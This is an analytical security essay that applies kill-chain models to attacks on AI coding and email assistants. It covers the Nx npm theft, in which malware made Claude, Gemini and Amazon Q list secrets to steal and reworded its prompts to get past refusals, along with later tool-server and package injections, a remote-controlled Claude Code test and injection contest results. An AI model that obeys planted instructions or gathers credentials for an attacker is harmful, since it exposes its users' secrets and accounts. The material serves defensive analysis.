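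The script collected GitHub and npm tokens, along with environment variables, which are settings where developers often keep passwords. It then looked for three command-line assistants: Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started it with the usual permission questions turned off and asked it to list files that might be worth stealing. The assistant only wrote the list, and the malware's own code then collected the files.

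The script uploaded everything to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account, lightly encoded but readable by anyone who knew to look. Wiz thinks this let the attackers avoid setting up servers that investigators could trace. Using GitHub also meant the malware could send data out only if the victim had GitHub's command-line tool, so an unknown number of people ran it without losing anything. A company's network monitoring would have had trouble telling the upload from a developer's normal work.

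The attackers also tried to sabotage victims' computers by adding a shutdown command to the files that run when a terminal opens.

In the second wave, the attackers used the stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz and GitGuardian counted the damage separately:

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| First wave, victims | Over 1,700 users | 1,079 repositories containing secrets |
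| First wave, secrets | Over 2,000 verified | 2,349, about half still valid |
| Second wave, repositories made public | Over 6,700, from at least 480 accounts | 10,767 |
| Second wave, secrets inside them | Thousands still valid | 82,901, of which 11,168 still valid |

The two companies largely agree on the first wave. Wiz's figures for the second are minimums, which may account for some of the gap between the companies' figures. In the third wave, the attackers used two compromised accounts to publish more than 500 repositories belonging to a single organisation.

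The second wave was probably avoidable. GitHub took down the stolen data on 27 August but left the tokens working. Wiz found that almost 90% of them were still valid on the morning of the 28th, and only about 5% after GitHub revoked them in bulk. Revoking them a day or two earlier would have left the attackers with few accounts to get into.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes how the attack continued at one company. An employee opened a code editor with Nx Console, and the malware stole their GitHub token. Two days later, a group that Google calls UNC6426 was searching the company's GitHub account for more credentials. It found some, used them to get into the company's Amazon cloud account, and gave itself full administrator rights less than 72 hours after the first theft. The group copied files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's internal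 code public. The company noticed on the third day and removed the intruders.

### How often the assistants helped

The assistants contributed little to the theft. Wiz found at least one of them on about half of the victims' machines, but many of these assistants weren't set up properly or had run out of credit. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received, and Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but its default folder limits blocked almost a quarter of its searches. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and produced 14 or 15 harmless files.

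The assistants helped the malware steal data in under a quarter of the cases Wiz examined. The malware uploaded more than 20,000 files this way, and they contained fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets. Wiz saw no sign that the attackers had stolen any cryptocurrency, although their first request to the assistants was aimed at stealing it.

GitGuardian's count is similar. Of 366 machines where the malware tried to use an assistant, 95 (26%) ended up with the requested list. GitGuardian says that many assistants refused, some on the grounds that the request looked like an attempt to harvest credentials. But the other 271 can't all be refusals, because Wiz found many assistants that were unable to run.

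The attackers changed their request several times in two hours. The first version openly looked for cryptocurrency wallets and keys, and the later ones sounded more like routine work. McCarty ran four versions on a Mac and reported how often each search worked:

| Version | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 100% |
| Second | 100% | 50% |
| Third | 20% | 0% |
| Fourth | 50% | 50% |

These rates come from a handful of runs. Claude's 20% is two successes in ten, and Gemini's 50% for the second version seems to rest on two attempts. The rates also conflict with what happened to real victims. The second version claimed to be part of an authorised security test. Wiz linked it to more refusals, but Claude accepted it every time on McCarty's machine. The models and their safeguards have changed since, so the useful finding is how inconsistently the models responded. McCarty concluded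 that the attackers were testing as they went. Their last version described the victim's computer as running Linux, although GitGuardian found that 85% of infected machines were Macs.

### The intrusion kill chain fits

The seven stages of Lockheed Martin's kill chain describe the theft well if an analyst applies them twice. Senate staff should perhaps have done the same when they analyzed the Target breach, applying the stages once to Target's supplier and once to Target.

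| Stage | Against the Nx project | Against developers | Control that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Found the flawed job | Chose tools that developers often have | – |
| Weaponization | Altered the release script | Added a stealing script to real packages | – |
| Delivery | Pull request to an old branch | Downloads from npm | Removal of the flawed job; npm's acceptance of unsigned packages |
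| Exploitation | Commands in the title ran | Installation script ran | Separation of text from commands; limits on installation scripts |
| Installation | – | No backdoor | – |
| Command and control | – | No channel to the machine | – |
| Actions on objectives | Stole the npm token | Stole credentials, then opened private repositories | Second login step for publishing; prompt cancellation of tokens |

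Two stages are empty because the stolen tokens let the thieves into the victims' accounts from anywhere, so they didn't need to come back to the machine. The last row is again too crowded, the problem Engel complained about, because it holds everything UNC6426 did between a developer's laptop and a production database. But every event has an obvious place, including the assistant's search, which belongs in the last row as one way of collecting data.

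### The promptware chain does not

In the Nx theft, the attacker's program was already running on the victim's computer before hostile text entered a model's context window. The first stage of the promptware kill chain therefore came after the fourth stage of Lockheed Martin's kill chain.

The attack also fits neither direct nor indirect prompt injection. The malware submitted a prompt in the user's place, much as Reprompt's link did with Copilot, but Reprompt's attacker had no other access.

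Rewording the request to get past refusals was not privilege escalation, because it gave the attackers no new powers. The assistants ran with the same user's permissions as the malware, which could have searched the same files itself. The malware also used an ordinary setting to stop the assistants from asking for permission, so the attackers didn't need to persuade them to skip it. Nor were the assistants confused deputies, since they had no rights that the malware lacked.

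The assistant's search looks most like reconnaissance, but the assistant didn't use the results to choose a next step. It returned the list to an ordinary program, kept no instructions and received no further orders. The attackers used stolen tokens to move on to other accounts, and a conventional script sent the data out.

An analyst who used only the promptware chain would therefore miss the stolen npm token, the installation script and the upload to GitHub, where a defence would have mattered. According to Wiz's figures, assistants that refused every request would have protected fewer than 100 of the more than 2,000 verified secrets. This is more a limit of the chain's scope than a mistake, because promptware by definition starts with a prompt.

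Wiz suggests that using the assistants gave the attackers flexibility and a chance of avoiding detection, but also gave the malware more ways to fail. Security software that recognises known malicious code may not flag a plain-English request to a legitimate program. Google Cloud compares the technique to "living off the land", in which intruders use administrative tools already on the machine, and advises companies to monitor assistants as closely as they monitor those tools.

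### Later thefts

In February 2026 attackers gave the assistant a larger role. They published two malicious versions of an editor add-on for Trivy, a security scanner, on the OpenVSX marketplace. Plushcap's *Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX*, which summarizes findings by the security company Socket, says the add-on ran local assistants in highly permissive modes when a developer opened a project. According to HEAL Security, the second version prompted the assistant to gather login tokens and publish them through the victim's GitHub account, and OpenVSX removed both versions on 28 February. OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) and NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail* also record the attack.

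The attackers still got in through ordinary code, but they now intended the assistant to both collect and send the data. Promptware's last stage therefore fits this attack better than the Nx one, and the assistant could have prevented the theft by refusing.

A worm that Socket found in at least 19 npm packages went further. Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools* reports that it added a hidden tool server to the settings of assistants such as Claude Desktop and Cursor. Instructions embedded in the server told the assistant to collect keys and passwords quietly. Although ordinary malware planted these instructions, the promptware chain applies from that point, because the assistant reads hostile text from a tool and the text stays in its settings. The worm also stole credentials directly, so it didn't depend on the assistant. npm has removed the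 packages.

In May 2026 Socket found TrapDoor, a campaign with 34 malicious packages in three registries. Bitcoinist's *Crypto Developers Under Siege As 'TrapDoor' Malware Hits Supply Chain* (2026) says the packages contained hidden instructions meant to make Claude and Cursor run what looked like security scans and send out the secrets they found. This method is close to ordinary indirect injection, but the packages also carried conventional malware that stole wallets and keys by itself.

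Other attackers have stolen assistants' credentials without using the assistants themselves. On 18 May 2026, attackers with an Nx developer's GitHub credentials published a malicious version of Nx Console, the add-on that had spread the first attack. The malicious version was available for 11 minutes. The Hacker News' *Compromised Nx Console 18.95.0 Targeted VS Code Developers with Credential Stealer* (2026) lists Claude Code's configuration among its targets, along with password vaults and cloud keys, and describes no attempt to make an assistant search. The Nx team said a few users were compromised and told everyone to update. Coker's *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (2026) reports that Symantec warned in October that malware called Aoki was stealing keys and tokens for several coding assistants, including Claude and Gemini.

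A laboratory test from November 2026 suggests what an attacker could do with such a key. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026) describes how researchers at the security company Darktrace started from a developer's compromised machine and kept Claude Code running in the background. It took instructions from text files on Anthropic's own platform, stored in a feature meant to give agents a memory. With nine instructions, the researchers had it explore a simulated company network, find a working account and copy a 1-gigabyte file to Anthropic's file storage.

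This technique adds the command and control stage that the Nx attack lacked. It resembles ZombAI, but ZombAI relied on ChatGPT following instructions in a web page, whereas here the attacker held the user's own key. All the traffic went to the address that Claude Code normally contacts, so network monitoring would have been unlikely to detect it. Darktrace hasn't seen the technique in a real attack. It told Anthropic about the test but had no vulnerability to report, because every part of the platform had worked as designed.

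## What surveys and experiments show about the stages

The promptware kill chain doesn't fit the Nx theft, but Brodt and colleagues applied it to 36 other attacks on AI products and recorded which of its seven stages each one included. They conclude that attacks are including more stages over time. Their count shows what attackers have managed at least once, but not how often attempts fail partway. Two experiments have measured the failure rate, and scans of the web give a rough idea of how much hostile text assistants are likely to encounter.

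### Thirty-six attacks, coded by stage

The 36 attacks date from February 2023 to January 2026. Brodt and colleagues call them prominent studies and incidents but give no criteria for choosing them. The attacks include EchoLeak, Reprompt, Morris II, HashJack and the three attacks on ChatGPT's memory. Twenty involved data theft. In others, the attacker ran code on the victim's computer, moved money or changed what the assistant told people.

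| Period | Attacks | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 4.0 |
| All | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 3.8 |

Brodt and colleagues' data support a total of 22 attacks with four or more stages, whether counted from their table of stage counts or from the entries for each attack. Their abstract gives 21 or more, and their introduction gives 15 or more. The 15 covers only attacks from 2025 and January 2026. The 21 may come from a miscount of 2024, because the text lists two five-stage attacks from that year and the table shows three (Morris II, ZombAI and the attack on the shopping chatbot).

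The same entries show how often each stage occurred:

| Stage | 2023 (3 attacks) | 2024 (12) | 2025 to January 2026 (21) | All (36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | 2 | 11 | 20 | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Persistence | 0 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Command and control | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lateral movement | 0 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Actions on objective | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 |

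Only three attacks include either of the two stages that Brodt and colleagues added in their February 2026 revision, reconnaissance and command and control. Reconnaissance appears only in the case of the shopping chatbot, which the researchers had built themselves, and command and control appears only in ZombAI and Reprompt.

Attackers gained remote control more often than that, because the count leaves out attacks such as the one that got Claude to run conventional malware and a similar one on Devin, an AI agent that writes software. A company that wants to know whether an intruder could control its machines should count them.

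### Whether attacks are getting longer

Brodt and colleagues say attacks have progressed from two or three stages to "routinely" four or more. Most of the increase happened between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 figure is based on three attacks. After that, the share with at least four stages rose from 58% to 71%. Counting one stage fewer in three of the recent four-stage attacks would lower the 71% to 57% and eliminate the rise. The longest attacks have had five stages since Morris II in March 2024.

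The count also depends on what qualifies as a stage. Nine of the 17 cases of persistence are retrieval-dependent, which may mean only that the hostile text stayed in a mailbox or shared file, as such text normally does. Without those nine, the number of attacks with four or more stages falls from 22 to 17. The share of such attacks still rises, from 42% in 2024 to 57% in the later period, so this choice affects the measured length of attacks more than the trend.

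Changes in the products explain the trend better. Attackers couldn't have poisoned ChatGPT's memory in 2023, because the feature didn't exist until 2024. Seven of the 21 recent attacks, and none of the earlier ones, targeted coding assistants, which can often run commands and read a developer's files. Brodt and colleagues link the change in targets to the growing permissions of AI applications. An attacker with no more skill than before could therefore produce a longer attack, because the assistant had access to more.

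Most entries are also researchers' demonstrations. Researchers have a reason to show how far an attack can go, while a thief can stop once the data is out. Researchers also probably find it easier to publish an attack that does something new, such as spreading between users. The paper's example of a real financial loss is Freysa, an AI agent that someone talked into releasing $47,000 in cryptocurrency in November 2024. That attack took three stages, and HashJack, from a year later, took two.

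The table is good evidence that persistence and lateral movement are possible in products people use, but weak evidence that criminals are using longer attacks. Longer attacks also aren't necessarily more harmful.

### The dispute over the jailbreak stage

Brodt and colleagues define privilege escalation as jailbreaking, and they record it in 33 of the 36 attacks. Few of those 33 entries describe a jailbreak in the ordinary sense:

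| What the entry records | Attacks |
|---|---|
| "Control bypass" | 12 |
| Text that overrode the assistant's instructions | 10 |
| Automatic tool use, automatic retrieval or a bypassed approval step | 4 |
| Role-play or a disguised request that got past a refusal | 3 |
| Instructions in disguised wording | 2 |
| Delayed tool invocation, or confusion about what a tool does | 2 |

The 12 control bypasses involved different kinds of control. In ZombieAgent, the controls were OpenAI's rules about which addresses ChatGPT could open and when it could use memory. In Reprompt, the researchers had to coax the model with a puzzle, but they also relied on Microsoft applying a check only to the first request. With the four entries for automatic behaviour and approvals included, as many as 16 of the 33 entries may describe something the product allowed rather than something the model had refused to do.

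The paper's definition covers limits that a developer sets in the system prompt as well as refusals, so the ten overrides fit it. But they fit initial access just as well, since Damianakis and Psounis define an injection as overriding trusted instructions. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two stages is often unclear.

PIAtlas, the catalogue in Damianakis and Psounis' October 2026 survey, sorts the same techniques differently, by what the attacker changes about the text while keeping the request fixed, for example that an assistant should forward some meeting notes. Its six classes cover changes to the instruction itself, its apparent source, how readable it is to a filter, the reason given for complying, the situation described, and the form the answer must take.

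Several of these classes cover parts of what the promptware model treats as a single stage. An override belongs in the first class, with the plain command. Role-play falls under changing the situation, and disguised wording falls under changing readability. EchoLeak got in through the automatic mixing of retrieved content, which fits none of the classes.

Damianakis and Psounis also classified 13 real disclosures from 2024 to 2026. Every one included a technique from the first class, and none combined more than three classes. They describe an attack that made GitHub Copilot run code as a plain instruction in a source-code comment, while Brodt and colleagues describe it as a control bypass. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first suggests that a plain instruction was enough to make the model comply. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that in many of the 13 cases, the decisive trick was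 in how the attacker delivered the text or got the data out.

The label matters because it suggests a remedy. For privilege escalation, Brodt and colleagues mainly recommend measures that make a model harder to persuade, such as training it on hostile prompts or marking off outside text. These would do little about a missing approval step. It would be clearer to reserve privilege escalation for attacks that overcome a refusal, and to list product flaws under the stage where the control should have worked. The link filter flaw in EchoLeak, for example, belongs under actions on objective.

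If an analyst drops the stage, the average number of stages per attack still rises, from 2.0 in 2023 to 2.8 in 2024 and 3.0 in the latest period. Most of that rise came before 2025.

### LLMail-Inject: where attempts fail

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest organised mainly by Microsoft researchers. The contest recorded how many attempts failed and where, which a list of successful attacks can't show. Contestants emailed a simulated assistant and tried to make it send an email to a particular address. Across two phases, 839 people made 461,640 attempts.

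The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and had four levels, using two models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini. In the first two levels, the user asked for a summary of the latest two or ten emails, which always included the contestant's email. In the third, the user asked about a project, and the contestant's email had to rank among the ten most relevant. The fourth worked the same way, but the contestant also had to get the assistant to copy a profit forecast from someone else's email. It was the only level that involved stealing data.

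Each level came with one of these defences, or all of them at once:

- **Spotlighting** marked the emails as outside text and told the model not to follow instructions in them.
- **A text classifier** looked for wording typical of injections.
- **An LLM judge**, a second use of a language model, read each email and decided whether it was an attack.
- **TaskTracker** compared the model's internal signals before and after it read the emails, to see whether its task had changed.

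Contestants knew which defence they faced and learned after each attempt which steps had worked. They couldn't see the assistant's answer, and they didn't know its system prompt or the exact name of the email tool. The first phase produced these results:

| Step | Attempts remaining | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Contestant submitted an email | 371,000 | – |
| The email reached the model's context window | 362,000 | 98% |
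| No defence detected it | 180,000 | 50% |
| The assistant called the email tool | 7,200 | 4% |
| It used the right address | 6,100 | 85% |
| It included the right content | 3,000 | 49% |

Fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded, and the largest drop came at the stage where the model had to act on an email that no defence had detected. Of the 183,000 emails that a defence detected, 34,000 (19%) made the assistant call the tool, compared with 4% of the undetected emails. Wording direct enough to make a model act also seems to be easier to recognise as an attack.

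Without detection, about 24,400 emails instead of 3,000 would have achieved everything the contestant wanted, assuming contestants had written the same emails. Detection therefore prevented nearly nine in ten of these successes, even though half of all attempts got past it.

The 98% in the second row is weak evidence about real mailboxes. The first two levels guaranteed that the model would read the email, and the others used a small synthetic database and a known topic. In the Morris II tests, retrieval was the weaker step.

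The success rate per attempt also makes the assistant look safer than it was, because contestants could retry freely and submitted many drafts. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also report the share of teams that eventually succeeded. On the fourth level with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried beat the text classifier, 53% beat spotlighting, 44% beat TaskTracker and 32% beat the LLM judge. Only 17% beat all the defences combined.

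Successful teams in the contest needed an average of 89 attempts against the classifier and 506 against the judge, though the numbers varied greatly between teams. Sending hundreds of strange emails to one person might attract attention. A real attacker could spread them over many people instead, but wouldn't get the feedback that the contest gave.

In the second phase, in March and April 2025, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Nobody then beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

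Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed the collected attacks on models that had not been part of the contest. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 23% against GPT-5. They succeeded 32% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection that had scored under 5% on earlier tests. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on the contest's successful techniques. With one attempt each, 18% of these worked against GPT-5.4 mini and 2% against GPT-5.2. Newer models again did better, but the SecAlign result shows that a low score on a standard test may not carry over to attacks that people have refined against live defences.

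PIAtlas suggests a reason. Damianakis and Psounis compared 4,000 contest emails with 4,663 attack templates from 13 standard tests:

| Technique | Standard tests | Contest emails |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a trusted source, such as a system message | 35% | 76% |
| Disguising the wording | 5% | 69% |
| Giving a persuasive reason to comply | 29% | 67% |

A language model assigned these labels, and one author checked 300 of them. Correcting for the errors he found lowers the last two contest figures to 63% and 59%. The sample also contains too many emails that triggered the tool. The gaps are large enough to remain despite both problems, but they come from a single contest.

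### Silent Egress: a leak that the answer doesn't reveal

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that automatically previews any link it is given. In their threat model, the user asks for a summary of a web page. The software fetches the page and puts its title, description and text into the context window, along with the user's private data. Instructions hidden in the page then tell the model to call its web tool and send that data to the attacker's server, while the user sees an ordinary summary.

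Lan and colleagues, who work at eBay, ran their experiments on their own machines with Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. They put the instructions in one of four parts of a page, reached the page directly or through a redirect, and asked for the data in one request or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs (88%). In 95% of those runs, its final answer showed no sign of the attack, so a safety check that read only the answers would have missed it. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

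The 88% is the rate of contact, but not every request contained private data. When the instructions called for a single request, contact occurred in 99% of runs and the first request contained private data in 97%. When they called for four pieces, contact occurred in 77% of runs and the first request contained recognisable private data in only 26%. Across all 480 runs, the first request leaked some private data in about 61%.

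For the split version, Lan and colleagues also report that private data appeared in the first three requests in 16% of runs, which is lower than their figure for the first request alone. That is impossible by their own definition, since the first request is one of the first three. They also define a measure of how often all four pieces arrived but don't report the result. Splitting a secret may help it get past a filter, but the paper doesn't establish how often the attacker would have obtained the whole secret.

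The researchers then tried defences on the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Agent tried to send data | Data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 67% | 67% |
| Labels around outside text | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and labels | 57% | 57% |
| List of approved domains | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
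| Block on sensitive words in the address | 23% | 0% |
| Block on random-looking data | 0% | 0% |
| All of these | 0% | 0% |

The list of approved domains produced the most convincing result. The model still followed the attacker's instructions every time, but the software blocked the request. The test was easy, though, because the attacker's server was not on the list. EchoLeak and SearchLeak got past such a list by going through an approved service. The block on suspicious addresses probably worked because it looked for a word that happened to be in the test server's address, and a real attacker could use an address without that word.

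The results for the last two filters are harder to interpret. These filters inspect a request after the model has written it, so they shouldn't affect how often the model tries. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking data when it is being monitored, but they don't explain how it would know about the monitoring. These two rows therefore aren't good evidence that such filters work.

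Lan and colleagues call the step from a manipulated model to a tool call "privilege escalation", although the agent was already allowed to use the tool. This gives a third meaning to a term that is already problematic in the promptware model. In that model, the attack would need only two stages, initial access and actions on objective.

The success rate was 88% here and under 1% in LLMail-Inject, but the results don't conflict because the tests were set up differently. Lan and colleagues deliberately favoured the attacker by using a weak model with almost no system prompt, placing the secret in the context window and running most tests without any defence. They also repeated instructions that worked, while the contest counted every failed draft. Neither number estimates how often an attack on a commercial assistant would succeed in 2026. The more useful finding is that in both studies attacks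 often stopped at a check outside the model.

### Hostile prompts on the open web

Attackers need somewhere to put their injections, and researchers can search public web pages for them. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 copy of Common Crawl's public web archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then reviewed the matches to remove pages that only discussed the subject, which left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

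Two search engines for internet-connected machines raised the total to 15,387 injections. Hardly any of them were after data:

| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, a source or a job candidate | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

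Some injections have more than one purpose. Nine of the 13 theft attempts targeted the system prompt and four targeted other secrets. Website operators placed 78% of all the injections on their own sites, apparently in many cases to keep AI companies from copying their pages. Only 1.4% were in visitors' comments, the route Tenable used to plant memories in ChatGPT.

About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as the technical headers a server sends with it. 54 templates covered 95% of the cases, so most of these prompts are crude and repetitive, and a filter could easily recognise them. The search method exaggerates this, because it could find only phrases the researchers already knew. It may have missed attacks in other languages or in disguised wording, and any that a site shows only to AI agents.

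To study persistence, Khodayari and colleagues also looked up older copies of the pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages they could find, 93% had already contained an injection three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. Many of the surviving injections were therefore old, but the figures don't show how long a typical one lasts, because the researchers started from pages that still had one. In January 2026 they revisited pages with injections in the visible part of the code and found that about a third of those injections had gone.

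The researchers tested 100 of the prompts by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page given in four formats. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Small models given plain text followed them most often, in 8% of runs, probably because plain text removes the clues that an instruction was hidden. Formats that kept the page's code led to fewer successful injections, partly because the pages were too long for some models to process. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

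The test covers only whether a model obeys a prompt after reading it. The models had no tools and no private data, so even a successful prompt couldn't have led to data theft.

Google published a similar search of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its staff looked for known phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to improve a company's standing in AI answers, instructions to keep AI agents away, and a few attempts to steal data or delete files. The theft attempts were unsophisticated, and one was a website owner's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

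Google repeated the search on several versions of the archive and measured a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't publish the counts, so the increase could be dozens of injections or thousands. It also didn't say whether it had allowed for changes in the number of pages in each version, and three months is a short period for judging a trend. Google expects attacks to increase in scale and sophistication because assistants can now do more for an attacker and AI has made attacks cheaper to run.

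Traps for AI agents are rare on the open web, at one page in 124,000, although Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes it as "slowly but surely filling up" with them. Most of the traps that Khodayari and colleagues found weren't set by thieves. But neither search could examine private mailboxes or calendars, where EchoLeak, Morris II and the Gemini calendar attack all began.

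## How attacks on assistants differ from traditional intrusions

The intrusion kill chain, NVIDIA's AI Kill Chain and the promptware kill chain share several stage names, but a shared name doesn't always refer to the same work. This table arranges their stages by what the attacker is doing:

| Attacker's work | Intrusion kill chain (2011) | NVIDIA's AI Kill Chain | Promptware kill chain |
|---|---|---|---|
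| Scouting | Reconnaissance | Recon | Reconnaissance, after entry |
| Preparing | Weaponization | Poison | Part of initial access |
| Getting in | Delivery, exploitation | Poison, hijack | Initial access |
| Gaining powers | No stage | Mentioned under iterate/pivot | Privilege escalation |
| Staying | Installation | Persist | Persistence |
| Remote control | Command and control | Iterate/pivot | Command and control |
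| Spreading | Actions on objectives | Iterate/pivot | Lateral movement |
| Taking data | Actions on objectives | Hijack, impact | Actions on objective |

An analyst who reads "reconnaissance" in an incident report needs to know which kill-chain model the writer used. For Hutchins and colleagues and for NVIDIA, reconnaissance is research that might show up as odd visits to a website or odd questions to a chatbot. For Brodt and colleagues, it is a search from inside the assistant, which would show up in the record of its tool calls.

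The promptware chain has no stage for the model following the planted instructions, a gap that the row for getting in does not show. Its initial access stage ends once the text is in the context window, and its privilege escalation stage covers only requests the model would otherwise refuse. Lockheed's chain separates the arrival of a file from the moment its code runs, and NVIDIA's separates planting the text from hijacking the model. In the LLMail-Inject contest, most attempts failed at getting the model to follow the instructions, since only 4% of the emails that got past the defences made the assistant call its email tool.

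Only the promptware chain has a stage for privilege escalation. NVIDIA mentions agents escalating their privileges as something to watch for during iterate/pivot. Lockheed's chain omits privilege escalation, although Malone later added it.

The last stages of the two models also differ. An intruder in Lockheed's "actions on objectives" stage may still be moving between computers, whereas by NVIDIA's impact stage the data is already leaving.

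### Text in place of a program

Hutchins and colleagues describe an intrusion as essentially breaching a trusted boundary, establishing a presence inside, and acting from there. In EchoLeak, the attacker's presence was an email in a mailbox that was meant to receive email. Lockheed's table lists six defences against exploitation and installation. One is patching, and the other five detect or confine hostile code on the victim's computer. EchoLeak put no such code there, so those five would not have applied.

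Attacks on assistants and traditional intrusions overlap. Intruders with stolen passwords can also work without malware, as critics of the 2011 model pointed out. And a hijacked assistant that can run commands may install ordinary malware, in which case Brodt and colleagues say a new, conventional kill chain can follow the prompt-based one.

A bigger difference is that the assistant already has its user's access rights. A traditional intruder who takes over one laptop usually has to find more passwords. After the Nx theft, the group UNC6426 needed up to three days to turn one developer's token into control of a company's cloud account. An email assistant can open a confidential contract on the first request because its user can. The access log would show an account opening a file it was allowed to open. A hijacked assistant therefore looks much like a dishonest employee, a case that the 2011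 kill chain already handled badly.

This is also the main complaint in *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026), a review of the promptware paper that the security company Kodem published two days after the paper's first version. Kodem argues that the real privilege boundary is outside the model, in the tools' permissions, the rules in the surrounding software, the isolation of whatever the agent runs, and the points where a person must approve an action. Many serious failures need no jailbreak, so a company that worries mainly about jailbreaks might train its model to refuse more and leave the permissions unchanged.

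Kodem now sells software that enforces rules on agents, so it benefits from this argument, but the promptware paper's own data support the argument. As many as 16 of the 33 attacks with a privilege escalation stage may have relied on something the attacked product allowed.

### Attacks that work only some of the time

The result of a prompt injection varies, according to Brodt and colleagues, whereas SQL, script and command injections produce the same result each time. Conventional exploits can fail too, but usually for a reason that an analyst can find, such as a different software version. A hostile prompt can fail and then succeed against the same assistant with nothing changed. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Crafting* notes that attackers may therefore keep revising a prompt until it works consistently.

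This variation makes it harder to use a technique that Hutchins and colleagues call synthesis. When Lockheed's team blocked an email, they worked out what the attachment would have done if someone had opened it, and so learned about the backdoor and its server in advance. An analyst can run an attachment on an isolated computer and expect it to behave as it would have on the victim's. The effect of a hostile email on an assistant is harder to predict because it depends on the model, the other messages in the context window, the user's question and chance.

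Suppose an injection works 20% of the time, and an analyst tests it five times. The chance that it fails every time is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

so a third of such analysts would wrongly conclude that the email was harmless. They would need 14 tests to bring that chance below 5%. For an injection that works 2% of the time, they would need 149. By then the vendor may have changed the model, and the customer may have no way to test the old one.

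Hutchins and colleagues reason that defenders who detect an intruder at a late stage can assume that every earlier stage succeeded and look for its traces. That inference is much weaker for assistants, because attackers can skip or merge stages. For example, a false memory in ChatGPT shows that hostile text reached the context window, but not that anyone used a jailbreak.

### Indicators that lose their value

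Lockheed's method depends on using indicators from one attack to recognise the next. File hashes were a fragile indicator even in 2011, because changing one character of a file changes its hash. But an intruder's program still had to do the same job, and rewriting it took skill. Rewriting a hostile prompt takes less skill, because the attacker can ask a language model for a hundred new versions.

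McHugh gives an example of three requests for the same customer record. They share almost no words, but an assistant could answer all of them with the same tool call. No hash would connect them. A regular expression (a pattern for matching text), which Hutchins and colleagues also list as an indicator, might catch one and miss the other two.

Infrastructure can also be cheap. In ForcedLeak, a 2025 demonstration against Salesforce's AI agents, researchers found that an attacker could pay $5 for an expired web domain that was still on the product's approved list. The 2011 paper is based on the assumption that intruders must reuse tools and servers to keep their costs down, but a $5 domain gives attackers little financial reason to do so.

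Some indicators remain useful. McHugh recommends identifying the channel the text arrived through and looking for patterns in the addresses that carry data out. To track an attacker's methods, he would record what the prompt is meant to achieve, such as which tool it targets and the order of its goals. He would give two prompts with the same aim the same label even if they share no wording.

Hutchins and colleagues' behavioural indicators come closest to this, since they describe how an intruder works. For EchoLeak, a behavioural indicator might be an answer containing a picture whose address includes text from an internal document, produced just after the assistant read an outside email. This indicator would apply however the attacker worded the email, but few defenders could see all of this activity. In EchoLeak, the victim's network would have recorded a request to Microsoft Teams, and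 in ZombieAgent the theft took place entirely on OpenAI's servers.

The evidence that better labels improve detection is thin. McHugh cites work by Giarrusso and colleagues in which a taxonomy of jailbreak techniques raised GPT-5's detection rate from 65.9% to 78.0%, but he acknowledges that this doesn't validate his own scheme. Simple text matching still has some use, since a few dozen templates covered most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web.

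### Entry and theft in one response

The thieves who broke into Target's network began moving data out 20 days later. In EchoLeak, the attacker's email entered the context window when the user asked a question, and the data left when the browser displayed the answer. SearchLeak was faster because the browser sent the data out in an image request before Copilot had finished writing its answer.

Under Malone's test, defenders succeed if they remove an intruder before the intruder reaches the objective. Target's security team had time to do this. With EchoLeak, only an automatic check could have stopped the theft in time, though an alert would still help the victim find out what it had lost.

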